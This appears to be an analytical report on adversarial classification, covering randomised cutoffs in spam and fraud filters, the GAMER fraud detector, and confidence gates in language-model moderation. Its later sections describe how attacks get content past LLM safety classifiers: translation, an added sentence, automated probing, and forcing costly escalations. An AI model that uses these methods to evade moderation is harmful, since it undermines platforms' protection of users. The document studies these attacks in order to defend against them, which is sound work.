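Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model doesn't fit spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. The detection probabilities that make the three attacks equally attractive are then different. If a detected attacker loses only the reward, the defender has to stop half of the attacks worth 40 and two thirds of those worth 60 to bring the average gain from each down to 20.

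*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies attackers who, when caught, lose the reward and are also penalized. Its main example is an attacker who guesses passwords to break into a server. Guessing faster makes the attacker more likely to succeed, but also easier to distinguish from a user who has forgotten a password. If the defender notices the attack, they block the attacker's IP address.

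Researchers calculated the best strategies for attacker and defender, using measurements of the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms in a real intrusion detector. Across 34 types of attack or settings, randomising the cutoff reduced the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed cutoff, or 15% on average. This assumes that the defender announces the probability of using each cutoff and keeps to it. Without that commitment, the average reduction was 9%. Randomising between just two cutoffs achieved much of the benefit.

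In the cases described in detail, the defender used a lenient cutoff 54% of the time and stricter ones often enough that the attacker did best by attacking at less than half the intensity. The detector's error rates are real, but the attackers are modelled as perfectly rational and all have the same costs, so the savings are best read as what randomising could achieve.

Randomising also helps only if the attacker has to give something up to stay under the strictest cutoff. Guessing passwords more slowly or stealing less money is an obvious loss. Adding innocent words to an email takes almost no effort, so a spammer would keep adding them until the message passed every cutoff the filter might draw. I therefore expect randomised cutoffs to work better for payments than for padded spam.

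### Trying again until it works

The usual objection to randomness is that an adversary can send the same item repeatedly, which reveals the probabilities and gives a harmful item more chances to pass.

Repeating tests makes random answers easier to interpret. In a simulation in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an adversary sent each test item several times and ignored the items that got inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%. An adversary can also average the answers, which only requires more tests. Estimating a pass rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 tests, so a ten-step search for a cutoff might grow to 1,000 tests.

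But a well-chosen randomised cutoff still works when the attacker knows the probabilities. Lisý and colleagues' larger saving came from a defender who published the probabilities. In the example with three attacks, an attacker who knows all the detection chances still averages no more than 20.

The main problem is that attackers can keep trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a filter catches an item with probability *p* on each independent try, it catches all *N* tries with probability *pᴺ*. With *p* = 0.9, it catches all ten copies of a spam message only about 35% of the time.

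They tested this with an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of each picture, classifies the copies and takes a vote. Its accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same picture if the classifier used fresh noise for every query, but resubmitting didn't help the attacker if the noise was the same every time.

One reply to the objection is to penalize each failed attempt. Take the attacker who earns nothing when caught and faces a two-thirds chance of detection when trying for 60. Without a penalty, the attacker can retry until one attempt succeeds and will eventually get the full 60. Success comes after two failures on average, so a penalty of 20 per failure leaves the attacker with an average of 60 − 40 = 20. Trying for 40 means one failure on average, which also leaves 20. With that penalty, retrying is no better than taking the safe 20 straight away.

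A refused payment can easily cost a fraudster that much if the bank blocks the card. Retrying spam costs less, though it isn't free. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) limit their simulated spammer's queries because each one means sending an actual batch of emails.

The other defense is to draw a random cutoff once for each sender and keep it, so that resending the same item gets the same result. A sender can still find this cutoff by changing the item a little at a time, but the result may not apply to anyone else's account. An adversary can also open more accounts and look for a lenient one. If one account in five has a lenient cutoff, ten accounts have an 89% chance of including at least one. Keeping a cutoff for too long also lets a fraudster who drew a lenient one repeat a successful theft, so the defender has to redraw cutoffs from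 time to time, in a way that senders can't trigger.

Fixing the randomness may also weaken a defence. Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed versions of three defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. Two were about equally strong either way. The third classified 88% of the altered images correctly with fresh noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns brought it back to 88%. The experiments used the same fixed noise for everyone, so they don't test a separate draw for each sender.

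### Switching between different filters

A defender can also switch at random between two filters that look for different things. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, confirmed that a filter that is easy to train is also easy to copy. But they found that switching makes an attacker's copy less accurate, because no single filter matches both.

They then asked how often the defender should use each filter. If an attacker crafts one item to get past a particular filter, the defender should use each filter half the time, even if one is more accurate. If attacks are indiscriminate, the defender should usually use only the more accurate filter. Vorobeychik and Li say that spam tends to be indiscriminate, while phishing aimed at a chosen person is more targeted.

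Switching between two filters may provide little protection even against a targeted attack. Suppose the filters disagree on 10% of items, and the defender uses each half the time. An item crafted to beat one filter always passes that filter and passes the other 90% of the time, so it succeeds 95% of the time overall. Two filters that are each wrong on 5% of items can disagree on at most 10%, so switching between filters this accurate can't reduce the attack's success rate below 95% in the model.

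In tests on the Enron emails, switching between two filters made them much harder to copy when both had little training data, but the advantage faded with more data because the filters became more alike. To get much protection from switching, a defender needs filters that are accurate for different reasons, such as one that reads the text and another that checks the sender.

*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates the learned model from the random decision about which items to act on, and accounts for limited resources. With this approach, a defender with a small review team could randomize which items to inspect without adding noise to the scores.

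### When honest people adapt too

Students who retake admissions tests and borrowers who try to improve their credit scores are responding to cutoffs, as spammers and thieves do. Strategic classification is the study of how to make decisions about people who change their data to get a better result. Researchers usually assume that the change doesn't make those people any more qualified.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which a university scores applicants from 1 to 100. Applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50. Raising a score costs a third of a unit per point, and acceptance is worth 1 unit. If the university sets the cutoff at 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 will raise their scores to reach it. A cutoff of 52 keeps them out, because going from 49 to 52 costs as much as acceptance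 is worth. But qualified applicants at 50 and 51 now have to raise their scores too.

The university could instead accept applicants near the cutoff with gradually rising probabilities:

| True score | With a cutoff of 52 | Chance of acceptance with graded probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | refused | 0 |
| 49 | refused | 1/3 |
| 50 | pays 2/3 and gets in | 2/3 |
| 51 | pays 1/3 and gets in | 1 |

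Each extra point now adds a third to the chance of acceptance and takes a third of a unit of effort, so nobody gains by raising their score. With one applicant at each score, the cutoff of 52 wastes one unit of effort. The graded rule wastes none but makes two thirds of a wrong decision on average. If a wrong decision counts as one unit, the graded rule is slightly better. Like the gradual loss of reach for borderline posts, it removes the sudden reward at the line.

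A randomised rule is hard to keep to. Once applicants stop changing their scores, the university can see who is qualified and would make fewer mistakes with a fixed cutoff of 50. But if applicants expect it to switch, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved that the decision-maker is tempted to switch whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest giving the decision-maker noisier information instead, because it is easier to withhold information than to make someone ignore it. In some of their examples, noise made decisions more accurate and fairer to groups who find it harder to raise their scores.

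*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) suggests another remedy, randomness that outsiders can audit or verify. It also notes that randomness would deter people who dislike risk more strongly than the theory assumes. Randomising helps only if most of the people who could game one rule but not the other are people the system should refuse.

A bank or platform that treats identical customers differently also has to justify this to them, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid it in some settings. For a payment filter, randomising who gets an extra check may be easier than randomising who gets refused.

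Hiding the rule can backfire when honest people need to respond to it. In the example, a qualified applicant with a score of 50 who wrongly guesses that the cutoff is 50 won't make the effort to reach 52, so the university will refuse a good student. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is better. This argument is weaker for fraud filters, since most honest customers never adjust their payments to suit a cutoff.

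### Making the evidence expensive to fake

A defender can also choose which evidence to rely on. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMER, a fraud detector that randomises the features one of its models uses. Several of GAMER's developers work at the Chinese payment company Ant Group.

One of the features is the age of an account. Fraudsters can buy a new account for about $21 and a six-month-old one for about $42, so faking this feature costs roughly $21. Whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the detector is to look at it. GAMER uses each feature with this probability:

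*p* = min(1, *C*/Δ*U*)

Here *C* is the cost of faking the feature, and Δ*U* is how much extra the fraudster would earn from the fake if the detector used the feature. If a fake account age would earn an extra $50, GAMER uses the feature with probability 21/50, or 42%. The fraudster's average gain is then $21, the same as the cost of the fake. If the fake would earn less than $21, fraudsters have no reason to buy it, so the detector can always use the feature.

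Relying only on such a model would throw away useful evidence about ordinary fraud, so GAMER combines two models. The first uses every feature, and the second is trained on data with features randomly left out according to the rule. If their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, GAMER treats this as a sign of faking and uses the second model's prediction, unless the first has already classified the payment as fraudulent.

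To set the probabilities, the payment company's security experts sorted features into three groups by how hard they are to fake. GAMER used the easiest group to fake 65% of the time, the middle group 85% and the hardest 90%. The estimates of difficulty may not need to be precise, since errors of up to 300% in a simulation lowered the average F1 score by only 6.5%.

### What happened with real fraud

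Tan and colleagues trained GAMER on payments from October and November 2022 and tested it on payments up to January 28, 2023. At the start of January, fraudsters found weaknesses in the company's existing detector and faked payments to exploit them, which doubled the company's loss rate that month. The test therefore includes fraud by real fraudsters trying to beat a detector. The Italian bank study had to invent fraud of this kind.

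Tan and colleagues report that GAMER increased the F1 score by an average of 67.5% over its own first model used alone. This figure comes from daily results, so it may give a lot of weight to days when the first model did very badly. The paper also shows a smaller gain of about 24% over ordinary models, from 0.534 to 0.666 with one type of model and from 0.550 to 0.683 with another. GAMER beat the best competing defence, which scored 0.583, by about 17%.

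These tests replayed past payments, so fraudsters could respond to GAMER only once it was deployed. Tan and colleagues estimate that the deployment raised fraudsters' costs by about 20%, and report that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. The company had also seen over 60% of fraudsters stop buying new accounts for faking when the price of accounts rose. This suggests that fraudsters respond to prices, as the game assumes.

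However, regulators' data showed that attackers moved to other payment platforms, so the company may have avoided 10% to 20% of attacks without preventing that much fraud overall. If faking were equally hard on every platform, fraudsters would have fewer easy alternatives.

### A correction to the worked example

Tan and colleagues illustrate their rule with a small game, but its printed solution doesn't match its payoffs. Faking a feature costs the fraudster $4, and evading detection earns $50. The fraudster's average profits are:

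| | Fraudster fakes the feature | Fraudster doesn't fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | 8.50 | 12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | 14.795 | 10.355 |

If the detector uses the feature with probability *p*, a fraudster earns 8.5 + 6.295*p* dollars by faking it and 12.5 − 2.145*p* dollars by not faking it. These are equal when 8.44*p* = 4, so *p* is about 0.474 and the profit is about $11.48. The paper gives 0.4515 and $11.342. At 0.4515, a fraudster who doesn't fake the feature would earn $11.53, so $11.342 isn't the most a fraudster can earn.

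The mistake makes little difference to the argument. Randomising cuts the fraudster's profit by 22% instead of 23%, compared with always using the feature. But most of that reduction doesn't require randomising. In the table, ignoring the feature altogether cuts the profit from $14.795 to $12.50, and randomising takes off only another dollar.

### Are fewer features safer?

Tan and colleagues also argue that a detector with fewer features is harder to fool. Each added feature creates more combinations of values, so the same training data covers a smaller share of them, leaving gaps that fraudsters can look for. In their simulations, a model trained on a dataset with 11 features held up better than models trained on datasets with 30 and 173. However, these were three different datasets, so the number of features may not explain the difference.

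Li and Vorobeychik found the opposite for email. They trained four kinds of spam filter on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words, and then let a simulated spammer alter the spam. A fairly small number of words gave the lowest error on unaltered spam, but the best number was higher once the spammer could make changes. If a filter counts "money" but has dropped "cash" to save space, a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. Misspellings work the same way. The more substitutes the spammer had, the more errors the filter made.

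Their simplest solution was to treat interchangeable words as a single feature. The filter then has fewer features, but a spammer gains nothing by switching between "money" and "cash". This made the filters significantly harder to evade.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the number of features matters less than which ones the detector drops. Li and Vorobeychik kept the words that best separated spam from legitimate mail, without considering how easily a spammer could replace them. GAMER chooses features by how hard they are to fake, and fraudsters have fewer substitutes for payment features than spammers have synonyms for words. It also includes features with probabilities of 65% to 90%, so it still uses most of them most of the time. Its results are therefore better evidence for relying on features that are hard to fake than for using fewer features. The simulated attacks on payment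 detectors also support this, since the random forest that held out best relied on card and terminal history that the attacker couldn't change.

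## Confidence gates in language model pipelines

A language model normally outputs text rather than a score like a spam filter's, so a developer who wants to gate its answers first has to get a number from it. That number is often a confidence, which estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right rather than how likely the item is to be harmful. A model can be equally confident that a recipe is harmless and that a death threat breaks the rules. The gate acts on confident answers automatically and escalates the others.

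### Three designs

In the simplest design, a language model labels each post as allowed or forbidden, and a person checks the label if the model's confidence is below a cutoff.

In the second design, a cheap model answers first and passes hard queries to an expensive one. If the cheap model costs *c* per query, the expensive one costs *C*, and the gate escalates a share *q* of queries, the average cost per query is *c* + *qC*. With costs of 1 and 100 and a tenth of queries escalated, the average is 11, about a ninth of the cost of sending every query to the expensive model.

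Such price differences are realistic. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a commercial model that costs about $0.000025 per comment, and estimated that 14 larger models cost roughly 20 to 300 times as much. The cheap model was slightly worse than all 14 at telling toxic comments from others, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one of them. The comparison used just 56 comments, too few to show that the models are equally good.

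Escalating a query to a larger model helps only if that model does better on the hard queries. If the smaller model gets 30% of them wrong and the larger one 25%, escalating 100 hard queries prevents a net five errors. The smaller model's low confidence doesn't show whether the larger model will do better, because a query that confuses one may confuse the other too.

The third design uses a decision model, which chooses from answers the developer has listed and returns a probability for each. One example is TypeSafe AI's Jev. In the company's public guide to screening messages for a chatbot, Jev answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the message is a harmful request, and rates how severe the harm would be. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide's strict settings, under which a probability of 0.35 on any of the four questions sends the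 message to review and 0.70 blocks it. A severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block.

For example, the gate sends a message with probabilities of 0.10, 0.42, 0.05 and 0.02 to review if its severity is 1 and blocks it if its severity is 2. The gate acts on the highest probability, so the three low ones can't offset the 0.42.

The cost rule for setting cutoffs gives 0.35 and 0.70 only if a review costs 35% as much as a miss and 30% as much as a wrongful block. Few operators are likely to have those costs. With the costs used earlier (100 for a miss, 20 for a wrongful block and 5 for a review), the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.75. If developers copy the published settings, adversaries also don't have to probe for the cutoffs.

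### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the developer makes it answer with a single digit that stands for a label, the probabilities of the digits show how strongly it prefers one label to the others. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used four digits, for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the rule is unclear". Here are two invented examples:

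| | No | Yes | Not enough evidence | Rule unclear | Lead over second place | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Doubtful case | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

The last column is 2 to the power of the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are:

entropy = −(the sum, over the answers, of *p* × log₂ *p*)

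Four equally likely answers would give four effective choices, and a certain answer would give one.

Token probabilities can mislead because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, for instance when a rule is ambiguous and the model settles on one reading. In moderation tests by Bachar and colleagues, asking the model to reason before answering made this worse because it raised the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. Some services also don't give developers the probabilities.

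The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model, but the model generates the number like any other text. Bachar and colleagues cite several studies that found such numbers poorly calibrated and sensitive to how the question is worded. When Yadav asked the 14 larger models to write a probability that each comment was toxic, the average gap between these probabilities and the actual share of toxic comments ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 depending on the model, though again on only 56 comments.

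Decision models return probabilities directly, but a developer can still misread them. For a question with *n* possible answers, Jev calculates its confidence like this:

confidence = (*n* × the highest probability − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Confidence is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the answers and 1 when a single answer has all of it. A confidence of 0.7 requires a top probability of 0.85 when there are two answers, but only 0.775 when there are four. Adding answers to a question while keeping the same confidence cutoff therefore makes the gate more lenient.

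The third source is a second model, trained on past cases to predict when the first one is wrong. It can combine token probabilities with the stated number and correct for a model that is usually overconfident. But it needs examples that people have labelled, and because it learns from past cases, its predictions can go wrong if senders change what they send, just as a filter's calibration can.

### Learning when to escalate

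Bachar and colleagues built such a second model for content moderation. Its inputs were measures of how strongly the language model preferred its answer, the confidence it stated, and whether it had answered that the evidence was insufficient or the rule unclear. They used a ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and penalises large weights, and then calibrated its output.

They tested it on nine language models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, most of them small and all now old. One dataset had 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For comparison, they escalated cases using one simple signal at a time, such as the margin between the top two answers.

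The largest saving came with GPT-4o mini on the text data. The test had about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. Bachar and colleagues report that the second model cut costs from $132 with the best simple signal to $38, or by 71%. Their formula for the cost is:

cost = miss × (mistakes trusted) + (review − miss) × (mistakes escalated) + review × (correct answers escalated)

This formula credits each caught mistake twice. Escalating a mistake already removes its cost from the first term, and the second term then subtracts that cost again. A plain total would add the cost of the mistakes that got through to the cost of all the reviews:

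| | Escalate nothing | Best simple signal | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Cost as reported | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Plain total, approximate | $127 | $219 | $123 |

On the plain total, the second model still costs about 44% less than the simple signal, but hardly less than having no reviewers at all. The study set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a miss, so a review lowers the total only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The reported costs imply that about two thirds of the answers the second model escalated were wrong, so the reviews barely broke even. With the simple signal, only about a third were wrong.

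If a review cost a twentieth as much as a miss, as in the earlier examples, both methods would cost less than half as much as escalating nothing, and the difference between them would be small. A second model is most useful when reviews are expensive, because its main advantage was finding about as many mistakes with less than half the reviews.

The results for videos were mixed. The reported cost fell from $37 to $22 with GPT-4o mini, but two of the open models gained nothing over the simple signals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the second model was worse than the simple signals at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, even though it lowered the reported cost. Each video test included only 45 mistakes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

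Bachar and colleagues also removed each group of inputs in turn. Removing the token probabilities usually raised costs the most, and removing the stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%. The answers "not enough evidence" and "the rule is unclear" helped as well, and a moderation team can use them to decide what to do next. Better evidence or a senior reviewer may settle the first kind of case, while the second suggests that the rule needs rewriting.

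### Confident about what people dispute

Bachar and colleagues treated each case as having one correct label. But people often disagree about whether a post is offensive, and a platform might want a person to review those posts in particular. Yadav tested whether a model's confidence could be used to identify them.

The test used 142,658 online comments, each labelled by several people, and oversampled the disputed ones. The share of labellers who called a comment toxic showed how much they disagreed. The test used the cheap model from the 56-comment comparison. Yadav doesn't name the model, but its price and product category match Jev's.

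The model's uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement (−0.04). Given one comment from the most disputed quarter and one from the rest, the model was less confident about the disputed one 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Yadav warns that a model can even be more confident about posts that people disagree on, which would hide those posts from reviewers, but a correlation of −0.04 is too close to zero to show that happening here.

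Many of the comments that the model misclassified with high confidence were sarcastic or used coded language. In the part of the sample that reflected ordinary traffic, the model also greatly overestimated how likely comments were to be toxic. When it gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of people agreed on average.

As a simple remedy, Yadav also had the model answer questions about six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and measured how undecided its answers were. This picked out the disputed comment 75% of the time, but only 52% of the time on hate speech from another platform. It also didn't improve on the specialist filter Perspective, whose score already tracked disagreement fairly well. A developer would have to check that the questions match what people disagree about on a particular site.

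Disputed posts aren't always the ones where a review saves the most money, though. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, of removing a harmless one at 1 and of a review at 0.5. If the share of people who call a comment toxic stands in for the probability that it is, the costs are:

| Share who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | leave up |
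| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.5 | review |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | remove or review |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | remove |

A review is most useful when around 17% of people object to the comment, and it has no advantage over removing the comment when people are evenly split.

By this measure, the model's ordinary confidence was a better guide to which comments to escalate than the six questions, which did no better than choosing at random. This advantage seems to have been partly luck, because the model overestimated toxicity so much that a probability of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of people calling a comment toxic, which is close to where reviews are most valuable. If the developer corrected the probabilities but still escalated the comments nearest 0.5, they would do slightly worse than random. It is safer to calibrate the probabilities first and then calculate which reviews save the most.

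A platform therefore has to decide whether its reviewers are there to reduce costs or to judge disputed comments. A gate that minimises costs will remove many disputed comments without human review, while a gate designed to get human judgment on them will send reviewers some cases where review has no benefit under the cost calculation.

### Meta's language model reviewers

Meta's language models clear posts from its review queue when they are highly confident that no rule applies, and they now also make decisions that used to go to people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports early test results. The company's systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed, and user reports of accounts impersonating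 celebrities fell by 80%. People still make the final decision in high-impact cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that language models have replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests. The company plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to the same report. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives the target date as the end of 2026.

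The accounts disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder says 2025. But 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese report from June 25, cites the same newspaper and says "this year", meaning 2026, attributing the figure to people familiar with the matter. The later date also fits Meta's own timetable better. In March 2026 Meta was still describing its more advanced systems as an experiment, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would "soon" cut back on outside moderators.

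Meta told the Financial Times that in tests since March its language models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. These are relative figures, so if people got 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. One insider objected that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly reduce their reach, and that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. The rollout has led to layoffs, mostly among outside contractors, though Meta disputes that its aim is to save money.

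Both sides could be right, because a small average improvement is compatible with many wrongful removals, and a model can do well on average but badly on certain kinds of posts. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board welcomes the wider reach of AI moderation but says it still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. Yadav's model was confidently wrong about many such comments, so a confidence gate might not send them to a person.

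Replacing 90% of reviews is also harder than replacing 50%. If Meta automated the easiest half first, its models' confidence scores are lower for the next 40%. Automating those reviews requires better models or lower confidence cutoffs, and an average from the first half wouldn't show how well automation works on them.

Meta trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models' confidence may partly reflect those decisions, including the mistakes. Staff have had to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. A confidence cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another, just as a cutoff for Perspective could become more lenient when Jigsaw retrained the model.

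Meta's figures don't show what share of the posts that the models clear from the queue break the rules. Nobody looks at those posts unless a user reports them or Meta checks a sample, so a sender would most want a harmful post to be cleared this way.

### Whether confidence survives an attack

To get a harmful item past a confidence gate, an adversary has to make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. If the confidence is low, the item still goes to a reviewer.

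Li and colleagues tested this while comparing eight systems: Jev, two GPT models from OpenAI, three versions of GLM (a Chinese language model) and two small safety classifiers from Meta. They sent each system the same altered items and applied the same rules to the answers, using 50 attack variants and more than 64,000 calls.

Three of the four tasks were rule-based, because the answer depended on whether the text contained something on a list, such as a harmful request. The fourth, recognising phishing emails, required an overall judgment of the sender, links, urgency and tone. The table compares phishing with one of the rule-based tasks, screening requests to a chatbot. The lower half shows how often one of the stronger attacks on each task got through, as a share of the items the system had caught before the attack.

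| | Harmful requests | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught without an attack** | | |
| Jev | 79% | 62% |
| GPT models | 79–81% | 61–64% |
| GLM models | 81–89% | 77–81% |
| **Let through because of the attack** | | |
| Jev | 9% | 29% |
| GPT models | 54–56% | 28–33% |
| GLM models | 15–28% | 8–11% |

Jev resisted the attack on harmful requests much better than the GPT models did, but had no such advantage on phishing. Some attacks that never got a harmful request past Jev got phishing emails past it. The GLM models, which did worse than Jev on harmful requests, did best on phishing. A developer who chose a model by its results on one task could therefore choose poorly for the other.

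The rates for harmful requests may also overstate the failures. Li and colleagues point out that letting an altered request through isn't necessarily a mistake, since a chatbot could have answered it harmlessly. They didn't check what a chatbot would write.

They then looked at Jev's confidence under this attack, assuming that the developer also sends a verdict to a person whenever Jev's confidence in its severity rating is below 0.7. This check is separate from the block cutoff of 0.70. The attack weakened the action on 19 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev had caught. Twelve went from block to review and seven passed. All seven had a confidence below 0.7, so the extra check would have sent them to a reviewer.

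This is encouraging, but seven cases from one model and one attack are very few. Even if a third of all such escapes were confident, a sample of seven would have a 6% chance of containing none. The result also comes from the task where Jev was strong. Confidence might behave differently on phishing, where about 18 of the 62 emails that Jev had first caught later got through.

The result also leaves out the 21 harmful requests that Jev passed without an attack, which an adversary would not need to disguise. Jev missed 38 in 100 phishing emails without an attack, so with those 18 added, more than half would pass.

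The extra check also has a downside, which grows with the number of harmless requests that get a low confidence. Jev already flagged 27% of the harmless requests in the test, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the share flagged in ordinary traffic should be lower.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of seven decision models, concludes that a confidence cutoff doesn't reliably screen out attacks and that developers should also measure how much extra review work attacks create.

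Hiding the probabilities gave little protection in Li and colleagues' tests. An automated attacker tried to get 50 blocked requests past each model. When it could see the probabilities, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra. When it saw only the resulting action, it got 4 past Jev and 14 past GPT-6 Astra. Seeing the probabilities mainly saved time, since successful attacks on Jev took a median of four tests instead of six. A fast, cheap gate is also fast and cheap to attack. The whole series against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents, while the same series against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds.

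Resending an unchanged item may work too. When Li and colleagues repeated identical requests, the language models changed their action 5% to 9% of the time, and Jev did so 1% of the time. This unintended randomness gives persistent senders extra chances, as a randomised cutoff does.

### Making the gate expensive to run

An adversary can also run up costs by forcing more queries to the larger model. That model can usually handle more cases than human reviewers could, but each one adds to the bill. In the example with costs of 1 and 100, escalating a tenth of queries costs 11 per query on average. If an adversary could force every query to the larger model, the average would rise to 101, about nine times as much.

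Li and colleagues briefly tested whether an attack could make systems flag harmless requests. The GLM models flagged 9–12% of these requests without the attack and 19–31% with it. The attack had no clear effect on Jev or the GPT models. If each flagged request then went to a second model that cost 100 times as much as the first, a rise in the flagged share from 10% to 25% would increase the average cost per request from 11 to 26 times the cost of using the first model alone.

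That increase applies only to the requests that the adversary has altered. Someone who just wants to run up the bill can more easily send hard queries, since the gate is meant to escalate those. An attack on harmless requests matters more when the adversary can add text to material that other people submit, because those people's queries then raise the cost. The material could be a shared document or a web page that many users ask a chatbot to summarise.

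The obvious defence is a spending limit, but once it is reached the developer must either accept the cheap model's answers unchecked or refuse honest users with hard questions, as a platform must when its review queue is overloaded. Limits on each account help here too. A company that charges for each query can also make senders pay for the escalations they cause, but a social network that lets people post for free must cover that cost itself.

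## Where the comparison with older filters holds and where it fails

A developer who is choosing a language model gate usually has error rates from ordinary traffic to go by. Spam and fraud filters came with such rates too, and they were poor guides to what happened once people tried to get past the filters. The same should be true of language model gates if five premises hold:

1. The adversary writes what the gate scores.
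2. The score responds to things the adversary can change without giving up the aim.
3. The adversary sees the outcomes.
4. The model and its cutoffs stay the same long enough for a search to pay.
5. The operator trusts items that score outside the review band.

An error rate on ordinary traffic is an average over whatever people send. Suppose a gate misses 2% of ordinary harmful messages. An adversary can look for messages like that 2% and send only those, and the gate might miss nearly all of them. The 2% therefore puts no upper limit on the error rate under attack.

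Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, caught 52% of ordinary phishing emails, while Jev caught 62%. Adding one sentence to the emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had caught, which lowered its catch rate to about 20%. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, so the gap between the two grew from ten percentage points to more than 40.

Not every attack needs all five premises. A spammer who guesses good words from public text never has to see an outcome.

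### Does reading for meaning help?

A language model gate mostly scores text that somebody else wrote, so the adversary controls at least as much of it as a spammer controls of an email. A card thief, by contrast, can't rewrite the card's history. In Li and colleagues' tests, the adversary could write a message, email or document, but couldn't change the developer's questions or cutoffs.

It is less obvious that adversaries can change the score and still achieve their aim. Adding innocent words to spam worked against naive Bayes filters because they added up a weight for each word. A model that processes the meaning of the text should detect a harmful request however much harmless text surrounds it.

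For padding, this objection seems right. Li and colleagues added 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text to harmful requests and got at most 5% of the requests past any of six models. The language models among the six change their answers about that often when a request is repeated. The researchers still call the result inconclusive because they had meant to compare requests near Jev's cutoff with requests far from it, but they turned out to have sorted the requests incorrectly.

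But a model can also give different scores to texts with the same meaning. Translating the harmful requests got 8% to 14% of them past each of the six models. Chance doesn't explain this, because one of the six, Jev, changes its answer on only 1% of repeated requests. The sentence that got phishing emails past Llama Guard 3 also left them just as harmful. Even if padding no longer works against these models, an adversary needs to find only one other change that does.

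### Watching for a search

Someone who writes to a chatbot learns the outcome from the reply, so the operator can't hide it, but the operator can watch for people who send one test after another.

An attacker who wants an image classifier to mislabel a picture typically sends it many slightly different versions of that picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting such attacks by looking for similar pictures among those submitted. They trained a neural network to recognise similar pictures, and it easily detected the best attacks of the time. They also described a general strategy for evading such detectors.

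Relying on similarity alone causes false alarms, since a security camera also sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore present a detector that finds runs of similar queries and then checks how the classifier's probabilities change over each run. An attacker chooses each picture in response to the classifier's last answer, which leaves a pattern that ordinary footage shouldn't have. The detector caught up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

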